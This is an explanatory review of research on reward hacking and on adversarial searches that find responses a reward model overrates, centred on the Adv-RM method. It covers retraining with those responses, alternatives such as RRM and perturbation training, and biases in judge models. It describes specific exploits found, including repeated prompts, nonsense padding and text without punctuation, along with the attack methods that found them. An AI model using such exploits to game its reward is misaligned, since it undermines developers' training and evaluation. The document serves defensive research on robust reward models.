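Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that caution early in training can make later reward hacking worse. They first trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy on preference pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The versions differed in how strictly training kept them close to the original model. They then trained each version against the mean score of three reward models and compared that score with accuracy on mathematics problems. Their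 measure of hacking damage was 31.1 for the least strict version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the strictest.

This does not test a penalty on disagreement. The researchers measured disagreement during the second stage, but the policy trained on the plain mean.

The evidence for their own claim is also weak. Three results would fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six. The damage measure counts only the moments when the reward score had grown more than accuracy, although accuracy had grown more for most of the training. The KL penalty in the second stage also depended on the strictness setting, so the three runs differed in two respects. The researchers blame a loss of variety in the policy's output, but their measure of variety was nearly the same for all three versions before the second stage, at 0.81 to 0.82.

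### Why search instead of penalise

Bukharin and colleagues argue for using disagreement to search for bad responses. Their main evidence is that the correlation between uncertainty and gold reward was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from the adversarial policy. They conclude that penalising uncertainty may add noise to training, but that very high uncertainty is a useful sign of a bad response.

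The policy that wrote the adversarial responses was trained to get a high score from the first reward model and a low score from the second. The first model's scores were similar in both sets, so the uncertainty among adversarial responses depends mainly on the second model's score. The −0.70 correlation therefore mostly measures how well the second model tracks the gold reward on responses written to score low on it. The policy could have found good responses that the second model underrates, but the correlation suggests that responses did get worse as the second model's score fell.

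A correlation can also be stronger simply because uncertainty varies over a wider range. If uncertainty varied about twenty times as much among the adversarial responses, the same linear relationship with the same scatter would produce a correlation of −0.70 for them and −0.05 for the others. This fits the view that disagreement is informative only when it is large.

The meaning of the −0.05 correlation is less clear, because the paper uses one symbol for two different quantities. It first defines uncertainty as the standard deviation of the two models' scores, in which case the figure means that disagreement on ordinary responses does not predict their quality. It later defines uncertainty as the first score minus λ times the second, with λ between 8 and 12. The second score dominates that difference, so a correlation of −0.05 would imply that the second model's scores barely track the quality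 of ordinary responses, which would be surprising for a model trained on the gold model's labels.

Even then, the figure would not show that a penalty fails. A penalty is useful if disagreement predicts overrating, which is how far a score exceeds the gold reward, and a good response can be overrated as much as a bad one. A penalty also acts on the responses a policy writes during training. Coste and colleagues found that disagreement rises on these responses, but neither set contains any from the middle of an ordinary training run.

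A penalty leaves every reward model's mistakes in place, so each new policy needs the whole ensemble to score its responses throughout training. If developers instead search for bad responses in advance, they can add the ones they find to the training data of a single reward model and use that model alone.

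## Finding responses that one reward model likes and another rejects

To find bad responses in advance, Bukharin and colleagues train a separate language model to write them. This adversarial policy earns a reward when the target reward model gives its response a high score and a second reward model gives it a low one. It starts as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that is also the starting policy. It learns only from the two scores, so the search doesn't need access to either reward model's weights.

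Earlier attacks on language classifiers started from an existing text and changed its words or style. The adversarial policy writes whole responses, so it can produce text that small edits to an ordinary answer would not. Once trained, it can also write bad responses to new prompts.

### Two versions of the objective

The first version of the objective looks for the largest disagreement among responses that the target scores above a threshold:

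maximise disagreement(x, y), subject to r₁(x, y) > T(x)

Here r₁ is the target's normalised score for a response y to a prompt x. The threshold T(x) is the target's average score for the starting policy's responses to x. The threshold varies by prompt because some prompts get higher scores than others, whatever the response.

A response can meet this objective and still be good. If the target scores an excellent answer at 5 and the second model scores it at 2, their disagreement is 1.5, but they differ only on how good the answer is. Bukharin and colleagues changed the objective for this reason. The first version would also give the same weight to an answer that the target scores at 0.5 and the second model scores at 3.5, although the target may be underrating it.

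The revised objective gives the two models different roles:

maximise r₁(x, y) − λ r₂(x, y), subject to r₁(x, y) > T(x)

The second model's score is r₂, and λ is a weight, usually greater than 1. With λ = 1, the objective is the difference between the scores. Scores of 0.5 and 3.5 now give −3, but scores of 5 and 2 still give 3, as do scores of 1.5 and −1.5. With λ = 10, scores of 5 and 2 give −15 and scores of 1.5 and −1.5 give 16.5, so the search favours the response that the second model scores below average.

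### Scoring three responses by hand

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each response, so Adv-RM combines the objective and the threshold into a reward with two cases:

reward = r₁ − λ r₂, if r₁ > T(x)

reward = r₁ − C, otherwise

The constant C is there to give every response that misses the threshold a lower reward than any response that passes it. Because the second case still includes r₁, a response that narrowly misses gets a slightly higher reward than one that misses by a lot, which moves the policy toward the threshold.

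The paper's appendix sets C to −25, which has the wrong sign for this formula. Subtracting −25 would give the policy a 25-point bonus for missing the threshold. The experiments must have applied a penalty instead, because the target's score rises in the training curve while the second model's score falls. The examples below use C = 25.

Suppose the threshold for a prompt is 0.2, and the policy writes a good answer, a fluent answer with a paragraph of nonsense, and one that is all nonsense.

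| Response | Target's score | Second model's score | Disagreement | Reward with λ = 1 | Reward with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −7.0 |
| Partly nonsense | 0.8 | −1.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 10.8 |
| All nonsense | −1.5 | −2.0 | 0.25 | −26.5 | −26.5 |

The good answer has the highest disagreement and, when λ is 1, the highest reward. When λ is 10, the partly nonsensical answer earns the highest reward by a wide margin. The threshold excludes the third answer, which would otherwise earn −1.5 + 20 = 18.5, the highest reward of all, even though the target already correctly scores it low.

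A penalty of 25 does not quite guarantee the intended order. An outstanding answer with scores of 0.5 and 3.0 would receive 0.5 − 30 = −29.5, which is less than the nonsense receives. This probably matters little in practice, because the second model rarely gives such high scores and the policy is learning to avoid both kinds of response.

### Training the adversarial policy

Bukharin and colleagues train the adversarial policy with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a simpler alternative to PPO. The policy writes k responses to a prompt (four, in Adv-RM). The algorithm compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others, then makes the response more probable if it did better and less probable if it did worse. The update for one prompt is

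(1/k) × the sum over all k responses of [ Rᵢ − average reward of the others ] × ∇ log π(yᵢ|x)

where Rᵢ is the reward for response yᵢ, and ∇ log π(yᵢ|x) is the direction in which to change the policy's weights to make yᵢ more probable.

Suppose the policy writes the three responses above and a fourth, ordinary one, which scores 0.7 and 0.2 and earns −1.3. The partly nonsensical answer earns 10.8, while the other three average −11.6, so its advantage is 22.4. The ordinary answer has an advantage of 6.3, the good answer −1.3 and the all-nonsense answer −27.3. At this stage, training therefore pushes the policy most strongly towards responses that pass the threshold. Once most responses pass it, they differ mainly in how low the second model scores them.

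*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that leaving a response out of the average it is compared with keeps the update unbiased, because the average is then independent of that response. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) recommends RLOO over PPO for training language models on human preferences. PPO often needs four models in memory, including a critic that learns to predict rewards. RLOO needs no critic, and it also produced better policies in the paper's experiments. Saving memory is useful in Adv-RM, which already has to run two reward models. In the Adv-RM experiments, training one adversarial policy takes about 12 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, about as long as training an ordinary policy.

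### Filtering the responses

Bukharin and colleagues collect responses from throughout the training run and keep those that the target scores above the threshold and whose uncertainty, defined here as r₁ − λ r₂, has a z-score above 1.96. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a response's uncertainty exceeds the average for the starting policy's responses. If those uncertainties follow a bell curve, only 2.5 percent of the starting policy's responses have a z-score that high.

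For example, suppose the two models' scores for ordinary responses each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. With λ = 10, the uncertainty has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 9.2, so a response needs an uncertainty above 18.1 to pass the filter. The partly nonsensical answer in the table has an uncertainty of 10.8 and a z-score of 1.2, so the filter rejects it even though it earns a good reward during training. A later answer with scores of 0.8 and −2.2 would have an uncertainty of 22.8 and a z-score of 2.5, and would pass.

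If the scores also follow a bell curve, fewer than one in 5,000 of the starting policy's responses would pass both tests. Sampling ordinary responses and filtering them would therefore find adversarial ones slowly, which is the reason to train a policy to produce them.

### How much the second model decides

Bukharin and colleagues tuned λ between 8 and 12, so once a response passes the threshold, almost all of its remaining reward depends on the second model.

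The filter has the same imbalance. In the example above, a response that the target scores at 0.8 passes if the second model scores it below −1.73, and one that the target scores at 3.0 passes if the second model scores it below −1.51. So the search mostly finds responses that the second model scores extremely low and the target scores slightly above average or better. If the second model wrongly gives a good response a low score, the search can return it as a bad one.

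Reward models make mistakes of this kind. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems with concise and padded versions of the same correct answers. An older model tended to score the padded answers higher, while several newer ones penalised padding so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. An Adv-RM search with the older model as the target and a newer one as the second model could therefore return long, correct answers. All five models also penalised expressions of uncertainty, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer began with one.

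Even reward models with similar training can differ widely. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. The rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer. The models also systematically undervalued references to some identity groups, possibly as a side effect of training against harmful content. A second model with this bias could give a harmless answer a low score because it mentions one of those groups.

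Adv-RM later retrains the reward model using the responses it finds as examples of worse responses, so any good response among them is mislabeled. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the same danger in a related method, which trains one network to exploit a reward model and another to detect the exploits. Some high-scoring responses are good, so the method treats a response as an exploit only to the extent that it both scores higher than the response people preferred and differs from that response in an unusual way, judging by the reward model's internal representation of nearby preference pairs.

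### Checking that a response is bad

The second model's score makes a response suspect, but confirming that the response is bad takes a judge that played no part in the search. Bukharin and colleagues use two definitions of a successful attack. Under the standard criterion, the target scores the adversarial response y₁ above a comparison response y₂, but the gold reward ranks them the other way:

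r₁(y₁) > r₁(y₂) and gold(y₁) < gold(y₂)

When two responses are almost equally good, a small error by the target is enough to meet this criterion. The experiments with a gold reward model therefore also use a strict criterion:

z-score of r₁(y₁) > 0 and z-score of gold(y₁) < −1.96

Both z-scores compare the response with the starting policy's responses. The target must score it above average, and the gold model must score it far below average. Bukharin and colleagues describe the second condition as the bottom 5 percent of gold scores, but on a bell curve it is the bottom 2.5 percent. Suppose an adversarial response has a gold z-score of −0.3 and the comparison response has a gold z-score of 0.1. If the target scores the adversarial response higher, the attack meets the standard criterion but falls far short of the strict one.

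The controlled experiments used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model from NVIDIA, as the gold model. Its preferences replaced the human labels in HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of responses to general prompts, and both the target model and the second model were trained on the new labels.

For reward models released by companies, there was no gold model, so people and language models judged the pairs under the standard criterion. Four annotators compared about 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced them, and they could call two responses equal. The language-model judges, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 405B, compared responses to 128 held-out prompts. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and an attack counted as successful only if the judge preferred the comparison response both times.

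Another way to avoid false finds is to be as sure as possible of a response's quality before searching for a scoring mistake. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, train a policy on preference pairs with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each step, they take this policy's most probable next tokens (words or parts of words) and choose among them based on the sum of the reward model's score for the text so far and a bonus for likely tokens. The result should be a bad response with a high score. It counts as a reward model failure if it scores higher than the response people preferred for that prompt.

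They also run the search in reverse, steering a well-trained policy toward low scores to find good responses that the reward model underrates. Adv-RM's threshold excludes such responses. Their method needs no second reward model, but it assumes that one policy reliably writes bad responses and the other good ones. To test this, Pathmanathan and Huang asked Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 whether the responses were still bad or good as intended. On two safety datasets, the method beat random edits and prompted rewrites at finding underrated good responses, but had no clear advantage at finding overrated bad ones, the kind that Adv-RM looks for.

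### Results with a gold reward model

Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with several simpler attacks on 128 prompts. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms. StyleAdv has a language model rewrite the response in another style, such as Shakespearean English or satire. The over-optimisation baseline trains an ordinary policy against the target for 150 steps, three times the number that gives the best results. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

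| Attack | Training prompts, standard | Training prompts, strict | Test prompts, standard | Test prompts, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms (TextFooler) | 9.6 | 0 | 18.8 | 0 |
| Change of style (StyleAdv) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Over-optimisation | 8.3 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Adv-RM | 99.3 | 92.9 | 100 | 100 |

Adv-RM generated four responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest uncertainty. The synonym attack had at least 50 attempts per prompt, but changing a few words rarely made the gold model's ranking conflict with the target's. The selection method also favoured Adv-RM, which could use the second model to pick its best attempt, while attempts from the synonym and style attacks were selected by the target's score. Using the second model to select among those attempts too would have shown how much of Adv-RM's advantage comes from the trained policy.

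The second model also had an unusual advantage in this experiment because it was trained on the gold model's own labels. A response it scored extremely low was therefore likely to get a low gold score too. Scores from reward models trained on noisy human choices track real quality less closely, so these near-perfect rates are more like a best case.

The over-optimised policy rarely met the strict criterion. Bukharin and colleagues found that many of its responses were good apart from small quirks, such as too much formatting. Adv-RM therefore finds mistakes that an ordinary policy seldom reaches, even after three times the useful amount of training. Adv-RM's success rate shows that the target reward model has serious errors, but not how often ordinary training would reach them.

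### Results against released reward models

The human judgements are the best evidence that the search finds bad responses, because they don't depend on another model's score. Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench: Skywork 27B and NVIDIA's Nemotron 70B and Nemotron 340B. The searches against Skywork 27B and Nemotron 340B used Nemotron 70B as the second model, and the search against Nemotron 70B used an in-house NVIDIA reward model. The table gives success rates in percent under the standard criterion.

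| Target and attack | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, synonyms | 20 | 56 | 2 |
| Skywork 27B, over-optimisation | 20 | 32 | 14 |
| Skywork 27B, Adv-RM | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Nemotron 70B, synonyms | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| Nemotron 70B, over-optimisation | 24 | 7 | 3 |
| Nemotron 70B, Adv-RM | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron 340B, synonyms | 18 | 38 | 2 |
| Nemotron 340B, over-optimisation | 18 | 23 | 19 |
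| Nemotron 340B, Adv-RM | 79 | 76 | 82 |

According to the annotators, Adv-RM succeeded at least three times as often as either simpler attack on every target. The samples are small, so the success rates are uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of about 73 to 93 percent for Nemotron 70B and 68 to 90 percent for Nemotron 340B. The difference between the two could easily be chance. Adv-RM succeeded in every sampled case against Skywork, but its true failure rate there could still be up to about 6 percent.

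For the two Nemotron models, annotators judged about a fifth of the attacks unsuccessful. They may have found the two responses equally good or preferred the adversarial one. Labeling every adversarial response as worse than an ordinary one will therefore produce some wrong labels.

Nemotron 70B was also the gold model in the controlled experiments, so the attack on it casts some doubt on those results. However, the mistakes Adv-RM found were high scores for bad responses. Such errors would make a gold model miss successful attacks, lowering the measured success rate.

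### Why one judge confirmed only 24 percent

Llama 3 405B confirmed 24 percent of the attacks on Nemotron 70B, far fewer than the annotators or DeepSeek-R1 did. Part of the gap may come from the counting rule, which requires a judge to prefer the comparison response in both orders. A judge that chose at random would confirm 25 percent of attacks, and one that always chose the first response would confirm none. The 76 percent that Llama 3 405B didn't confirm may therefore include many pairs for which its choice changed with the order, so the low figure doesn't mean that it usually preferred the adversarial response. Llama 3 405B's rates of 1 to 2 percent for the synonym attack would also fit a strong position bias.

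The judge may also have missed the flaws. The attacks on this target put nonsense in the middle of long answers, and Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial responses can fool a judge model as well as a reward model. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) damaged 2,400 answers in 22 ways and showed them to five language models commonly used as judges. On average, the judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of the cases. Newer models may do better, but Llama 3 405B dates from the same year.

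Another possible reason is that the judge and the target are related. NVIDIA built its 70-billion-parameter reward model on Llama 3.1, so the two may overlook the same flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language-model judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family. This happens because the judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it themselves. In that experiment, the judges graded answers to questions with known solutions, so the result only suggests what might happen when a judge checks a reward model.

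A preference for text by related models is a less likely explanation. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that judges from every family it tested favored responses from their own family. But a policy that began as a Llama model wrote the adversarial responses in all three attacks, and Llama 3 405B still confirmed 99 percent of those against Skywork and 82 percent of those against Nemotron 340B.

The judge models can also err in the other direction. DeepSeek-R1 counted 56 percent of the synonym attacks on Skywork as successful, while people counted only 20 percent. Developers who use a judge model to check the responses Adv-RM finds should therefore compare the judge model's judgments with human ones beforehand, on a sample from the same target reward model.

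### Which parts of the method matter

Bukharin and colleagues also tested the method without some of its parts, again using the gold reward model to measure the results. These rates appear to use the strict criterion on training prompts, since the full method's rate matches the one for that setting.

| Version | Success rate, percent |
|---|---|
| Full method | 92.9 |
| Without filtering | 73.3 |
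| With equal weights for the two models | 16.4 |
| Without the threshold | 0 |

The hand-scored responses explain this pattern. With equal weights, a good answer can get as much reward as a bad one if the target scores it high enough. Without the threshold, the policy gets the most reward from text that both models score very low, which never counts as a successful attack on the target. The filter matters less, since almost three quarters of the responses meet the strict criterion without it. Most of the success therefore comes from training the policy with the reward.

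With equal weights, a large gap between the two models' scores usually failed to identify a very bad response in this experiment, even when the target's score was above the threshold. The search became reliable when it looked for very low scores from the second model.

### The flaws it found

The adversarial policy found a different weakness in each released reward model. Skywork 27B gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. Nemotron 70B rewarded long answers with meaningless text in the middle, and Nemotron 340B gave high scores to text without punctuation. A person would quickly notice any of these flaws, but the preference pairs used to train a reward model probably contain few examples of them, because ordinary language models rarely write this way.

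Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search for general traits that a reward model overrates, because a collection of bad responses doesn't show which trait is responsible. One language model proposes a trait, and another rewrites responses to add or remove it while changing as little else as possible. The researchers keep traits that raise the reward model's score but make a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, less likely to prefer the response. Adv-RM also looks for cases where one model's verdict is high and another's is low, but here each result comes with a description that a person can check.

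The researchers also applied the method to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a newer reward model that then ranked first on RewardBench 2. It gave higher scores to some responses with three spaces between words. It also gave higher scores to answers that invented details about events that never happened, although the judge preferred those versions only 15.6 percent of the time. The researchers tested their final 17 candidate traits on new prompts with three different rewriting models, and ten held up for both the reward model and the judge. The other seven had already passed earlier statistical tests and a manual check, which is a good reason to confirm findings on prompts that weren't used in the search.

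The reward models that Adv-RM attacked date from 2024, and newer ones score much higher on benchmarks. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists average scores on RM-Bench, another test of reward models: 69.5 for Nemotron 340B, 67.6 for a slightly later version of Skywork 27B, and 92.8 for the newer Skywork model with the spacing flaw. Adv-RM might succeed less often against such models, but a high benchmark score doesn't rule out simple flaws.

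### Whether the attacks transfer

Bukharin and colleagues also tested whether responses written to exploit one reward model exploit another. They found weak transfer involving Skywork 27B and none between the two Nemotron models.

The search setup guarantees part of this result. Nemotron 70B was the second model in the searches against Skywork 27B and Nemotron 340B, so those searches selected responses that Nemotron 70B scores very low, which could hardly fool it. Testing whether responses found against Nemotron 70B fool Nemotron 340B is more informative, because that search did not use Nemotron 340B. The lack of transfer there suggests that the larger model does not share the smaller one's tendency to give high scores to long answers containing nonsense.

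Because adversarial responses transfer weakly between reward models, a developer cannot rely on those found for someone else's model and has to run a new search for each target model.

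## Retraining the reward model on the responses found

The search produces a set of suspect responses that the target reward model overrates. Bukharin and colleagues turn each response into a preference pair, add the pairs to the original training data and train a new reward model on the combined set.

### Making a pair without human labels

The adversarial response becomes the rejected half of the pair. The preferred half is a response from the starting policy to the same prompt. This response has to score above the starting policy's average for that prompt, which makes it less likely to be a poor answer. The target also has to score the adversarial response above the preferred one. Nobody has to read the pairs, and if the labels are right, the target ranks every pair incorrectly.

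Such pairs have a large effect on the target reward model's weights during training. Suppose the model gives the ordinary response a raw score of 1 and the adversarial response a raw score of 3. The predicted probability that a person prefers the ordinary response is 1 / (1 + e²) = 0.119, and the loss is −log 0.119 = 2.13. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be only 0.13.

The size of each update depends on how steeply the loss falls as the preferred response's score rises. For each pair, this slope is 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gives the labelled choice. The slope is 0.88 for the adversarial pair and 0.12 for the pair with the scores swapped. One adversarial pair therefore contributes about as much to the update as seven pairs that the model already ranks correctly by the same margin.

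Bukharin and colleagues train the new reward model from scratch, so it doesn't start with the target's mistakes. At first it scores both responses in a pair about equally, with a loss of about 0.69 and a slope of 0.5. Training on the ordinary pairs would then lead it to learn the same patterns that caused the target's mistakes. As it learns them, the loss on the adversarial pairs rises, and those pairs have a stronger corrective effect.

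### When the label is wrong

Some of these labels will be wrong, as the human judgements of the Nemotron attacks showed. The target scores every adversarial response above its partner, whether or not the response is worse, so a wrong label produces the same high loss as a correct one and affects the training just as much.

Random mistakes of this kind do limited damage. Suppose 20 percent of the labels are wrong and the reward model can't distinguish them from the correct ones. The average loss is lowest when the model gives the correct choice a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to a score gap of log 4, or 1.39. The model still ranks the adversarial responses lower, but by a smaller margin than with clean labels.

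Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because averaging over more pairs doesn't remove them. If the second reward model scores long, correct answers too low, the labels will all be wrong in the same direction, and the new reward model will learn that bias from them.

Pathmanathan and Huang pair each overrated bad response their search finds with the response people preferred for that prompt, and each underrated good response with the one people rejected, so every pair still relies on a human judgement. They also suggest having human annotators check the new pairs, although they skipped this step in their own experiments to save money.

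The researchers run the search only for the 5 percent of training pairs with the lowest loss, citing earlier evidence that these pairs influence the reward model most. Their tables show the training data growing by 10 percent, which is consistent with adding two new pairs for each one selected. After retraining from scratch, the reward models performed better on average on padded, repetitive and misspelled text, but slightly worse on text with capitalised words. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on the other. With 512 test pairs per dataset, the drops are about three and nine pairs, which could easily be due to chance.

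### How many pairs and how many rounds

Bukharin and colleagues add around 1,000 adversarial pairs to the original data. In the experiment with a gold reward model, this number produced the best final policies, and adding more made them worse. The researchers suspect overfitting, because the adversarial responses are not very diverse. This is plausible because the searches found one conspicuous weakness in each released reward model, such as giving high scores to text without punctuation. The first few hundred examples may be enough to train a reward model to penalize missing punctuation. Thousands more would add little information while taking up a growing share of the training data.

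Fixing one weakness can leave others, so they ran a new search against the retrained reward model, added the responses it found to the data, and trained from scratch again. They stopped after two rounds, when the search no longer succeeded. Further rounds also improved the policies very little.

A failed search doesn't prove that the reward model is robust, because a stronger search might succeed. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained a retriever, a model that scores passages for a search engine, to resist small edits to the text, then attacked it with such edits. A search of up to 128 steps succeeded 9 percent of the time, but one of up to 512 steps that also tried more edits at each step succeeded 78 percent of the time. The stopping rule in Adv-RM is open to the same problem, since it depends on how long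 the adversarial policy trains and on what the second reward model can detect.

### What the rounds cost

Bukharin and colleagues put ordinary training at 224 A100 hours (one A100 hour is one hour on one NVIDIA A100 GPU) and Adv-RM with two rounds at 672. The times they give for each step reproduce both totals:

| Step | Ordinary training | Adv-RM, two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| First reward model (4 hours on 8 GPUs) | 32 | 32 |
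| Adversarial policies (12 hours on 16 GPUs each) | 0 | 2 × 192 = 384 |
| Retrained reward models | 0 | 2 × 32 = 64 |
| Final policy (12 hours on 16 GPUs) | 192 | 192 |
| Total | 224 | 672 |

The searches account for most of the extra hours. The total excludes training the second reward model, which would add at least 32 hours if the developer doesn't already have one, and a third search to confirm that the attack has stopped working, which would add another 192. With both, the total is 896 hours, four times as many as ordinary training takes.

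The ratio improves if a developer trains more than one policy with the same reward model. The twice-retrained reward model takes 480 hours to produce, compared with 32 for an ordinary one, but each policy takes 192 hours to train with either one. For five policies, the total is 1,440 hours with the retrained model, 45 percent more than the 992 hours with the ordinary one. This assumes that none of the later policies exploits a weakness that the search missed.

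### A cheaper source of extra pairs

One of the methods that Bukharin and colleagues compared with Adv-RM is *RRM* (robust reward model; Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). It makes its extra pairs by matching responses already in the preference data with the wrong prompts, so it needs no search.

RRM targets features that predict people's choices without depending on the prompt. For example, if people usually chose answers with bold headings, a reward model could predict their choices from bold type alone. For a prompt about baking bread, RRM adds a pair in which a plain answer about bread is labeled the winner over an answer about tides with bold headings. It also adds a pair in which neither answer is about bread, and labels it a tie even if only one answer has bold type. Across many such pairs, bold type stops predicting the winner.

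For each prompt, the method draws two other prompts at random and uses their four responses as off-topic responses. Each of the two original responses is labeled better than each of the four off-topic ones, which gives eight pairs. The off-topic responses are labeled as ties with one another, which gives six more, for a total of 14 new pairs per original pair. Most are too easy to teach the model much, so Liu and colleagues took a random half and kept only the pairs on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Their training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

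The biggest visible effect was on length. People preferred the longer response in about 60 percent of the original pairs. When the ordinary reward model chose the best of 64 responses, its choices averaged 2,992 characters, compared with 1,770 for the RRM-trained model. In length-corrected comparisons with GPT-4's answers, the RRM-trained model's choices won 62.8 percent of the time and the ordinary model's won 40.5 percent.

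RRM's pairs are very different from the ones that Adv-RM finds. When Bukharin and colleagues tried off-topic responses as an attack on their target reward model, none succeeded. Adding pairs that a reward model mostly ranks correctly can evidently still improve it, perhaps because they weaken its reliance on features such as length before a policy can exaggerate them.

### Policies trained on the new reward model

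Bukharin and colleagues trained policies against the new reward model and four alternatives: a single ordinary reward model, the mean of an ensemble, the mean minus a penalty on disagreement, and a reward model trained with RRM. They tuned the strength of the disagreement penalty and the amount of RRM data. All policies started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

In the setting with a gold reward model, a policy trained on the single reward model performed best after about 50 steps. Training on the Adv-RM reward model led to a higher gold reward, with very little reward hacking and little growth in length, and it matched or beat every alternative. However, it raised the peak gold reward only slightly, and most of the benefit came later in training, when other policies were getting worse.

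The other setting used human preference data, with no gold model. Llama 3 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and the Nemotron 70B reward model judged the policies' responses to 128 held-out prompts. With the Adv-RM reward model, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many training steps as with the single reward model. RRM also did well, but training on the Adv-RM reward model was much more stable. Bukharin and colleagues note that a developer could use both methods together, since RRM adds off-topic text to the training data and Adv-RM adds text that fools the target reward model.

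These results matter most to developers who can't tell when to stop training. A developer with a reliable measure of quality could train on an ordinary reward model, stop at the peak and get nearly the same policy with a third of the compute. Many developers probably don't have a measure that reliable, because human evaluation is expensive and can miss a gradual decline. For them, a longer stable period lowers the risk of training past the peak.

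In the second setting, no human judges checked the model judges, which can miss the same flaws as the reward models. All the policies had 8 billion parameters, and stronger policies may find weaknesses that an adversarial policy of that size can't.

### Why RewardBench barely moves

RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Adv-RM raised the overall score only slightly, from 83.3 to 84.0, even though the reward model lasted two to three times as long in training. The table shows the changes by category, alongside those Liu and colleagues report for RRM. The two experiments used different base models and training data, so only the changes are worth comparing.

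| Category | Ordinary → Adv-RM | Ordinary → RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.2 → 96.1 | 97.8 → 96.5 |
| Chat Hard | 61.2 → 64.0 | 51.5 → 65.6 |
| Safety | 85.4 → 85.1 | 78.5 → 83.9 |
| Reasoning | 89.4 → 90.7 | 94.6 → 90.6 |
| Average | 83.3 → 84.0 | 80.6 → 84.2 |

Adv-RM improved on the harder chat comparisons and on reasoning, and got slightly worse elsewhere. RRM gained far more overall but lost four points in reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that features unrelated to the prompt matter less in mathematics and coding, where answers are objectively right or wrong.

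A benchmark of ordinary pairs can't measure much of what Adv-RM repairs. If one benchmark pair in a thousand contains the kind of text that fools the target, repairing the weakness completely would raise the score by at most 0.1 points. But a policy in training can move toward such text however rare it is in the benchmark. Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which version of each reward model to keep, so both scores are probably a little high.

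Other reward models can also be accurate without being robust. Tamber and colleagues attacked three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong family of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs. Random edits to characters and words eventually made a rejected response outscore the preferred one in 86 percent of cases for the 1-billion-parameter model, 57 percent for the 3-billion model and 84 percent for the 8-billion model. Inserting an irrelevant sentence into a good answer caused errors more often in the largest model than in the two smaller ones.

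### Training on deliberately damaged text

Tamber and colleagues also propose a way to train reward models that avoids Adv-RM's labelling problem. They damage a response themselves, so they know that the damaged version shouldn't score higher than the original. If it does, training adds a penalty:

penalty = w × (damaged score − original score)²

The penalty is zero when the damaged version scores no higher than the original, and w sets the penalty's strength. They tried several kinds of damage. One makes random edits to characters and words. Another, HotFlip, uses the reward model's gradients to find replacement words or parts of words that will raise the score. A third inserts an unrelated sentence.

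They also tested two other methods. Projected gradient descent (PGD) slightly shifts the numbers that represent each token inside the network, in the direction that most increases the loss, without changing the text. The model then trains on both the original and the shifted version. Paraphrase training teaches the model to give similar scores to two wordings of the same response, but it added little robustness, so the researchers left it out of their combined method.

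The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against a reward model with 3 billion parameters. In the first three columns, the attacker edits a rejected response until it outscores the preferred one. The attacks in the third column use a language model to suggest swaps that fit the context. In the last column, the attack succeeds if an irrelevant sentence raises a good response's score.

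| Training | Random edits | HotFlip swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Random edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| HotFlip | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| PGD | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

The numbers are high partly because the attack could take up to 512 steps and test 256 versions at each one. The combined method still made the attack harder, raising the average number of steps that random edits needed from 98 to 276. Plausible word swaps remained a serious weakness under every method.

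Protection against one attack often failed to carry over to another. HotFlip training, for example, did not even roughly halve the success of random edits or inserted sentences, and it barely affected plausible swaps. This is a reason for caution about Adv-RM, because Bukharin and colleagues tested their retrained reward models against new Adv-RM searches but, as Tamber and colleagues point out, not against standard attacks. The combined method has the opposite gap, because it covers only the kinds of damage its designers thought of, while an adversarial policy can discover others.

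### Robustness, accuracy and better policies

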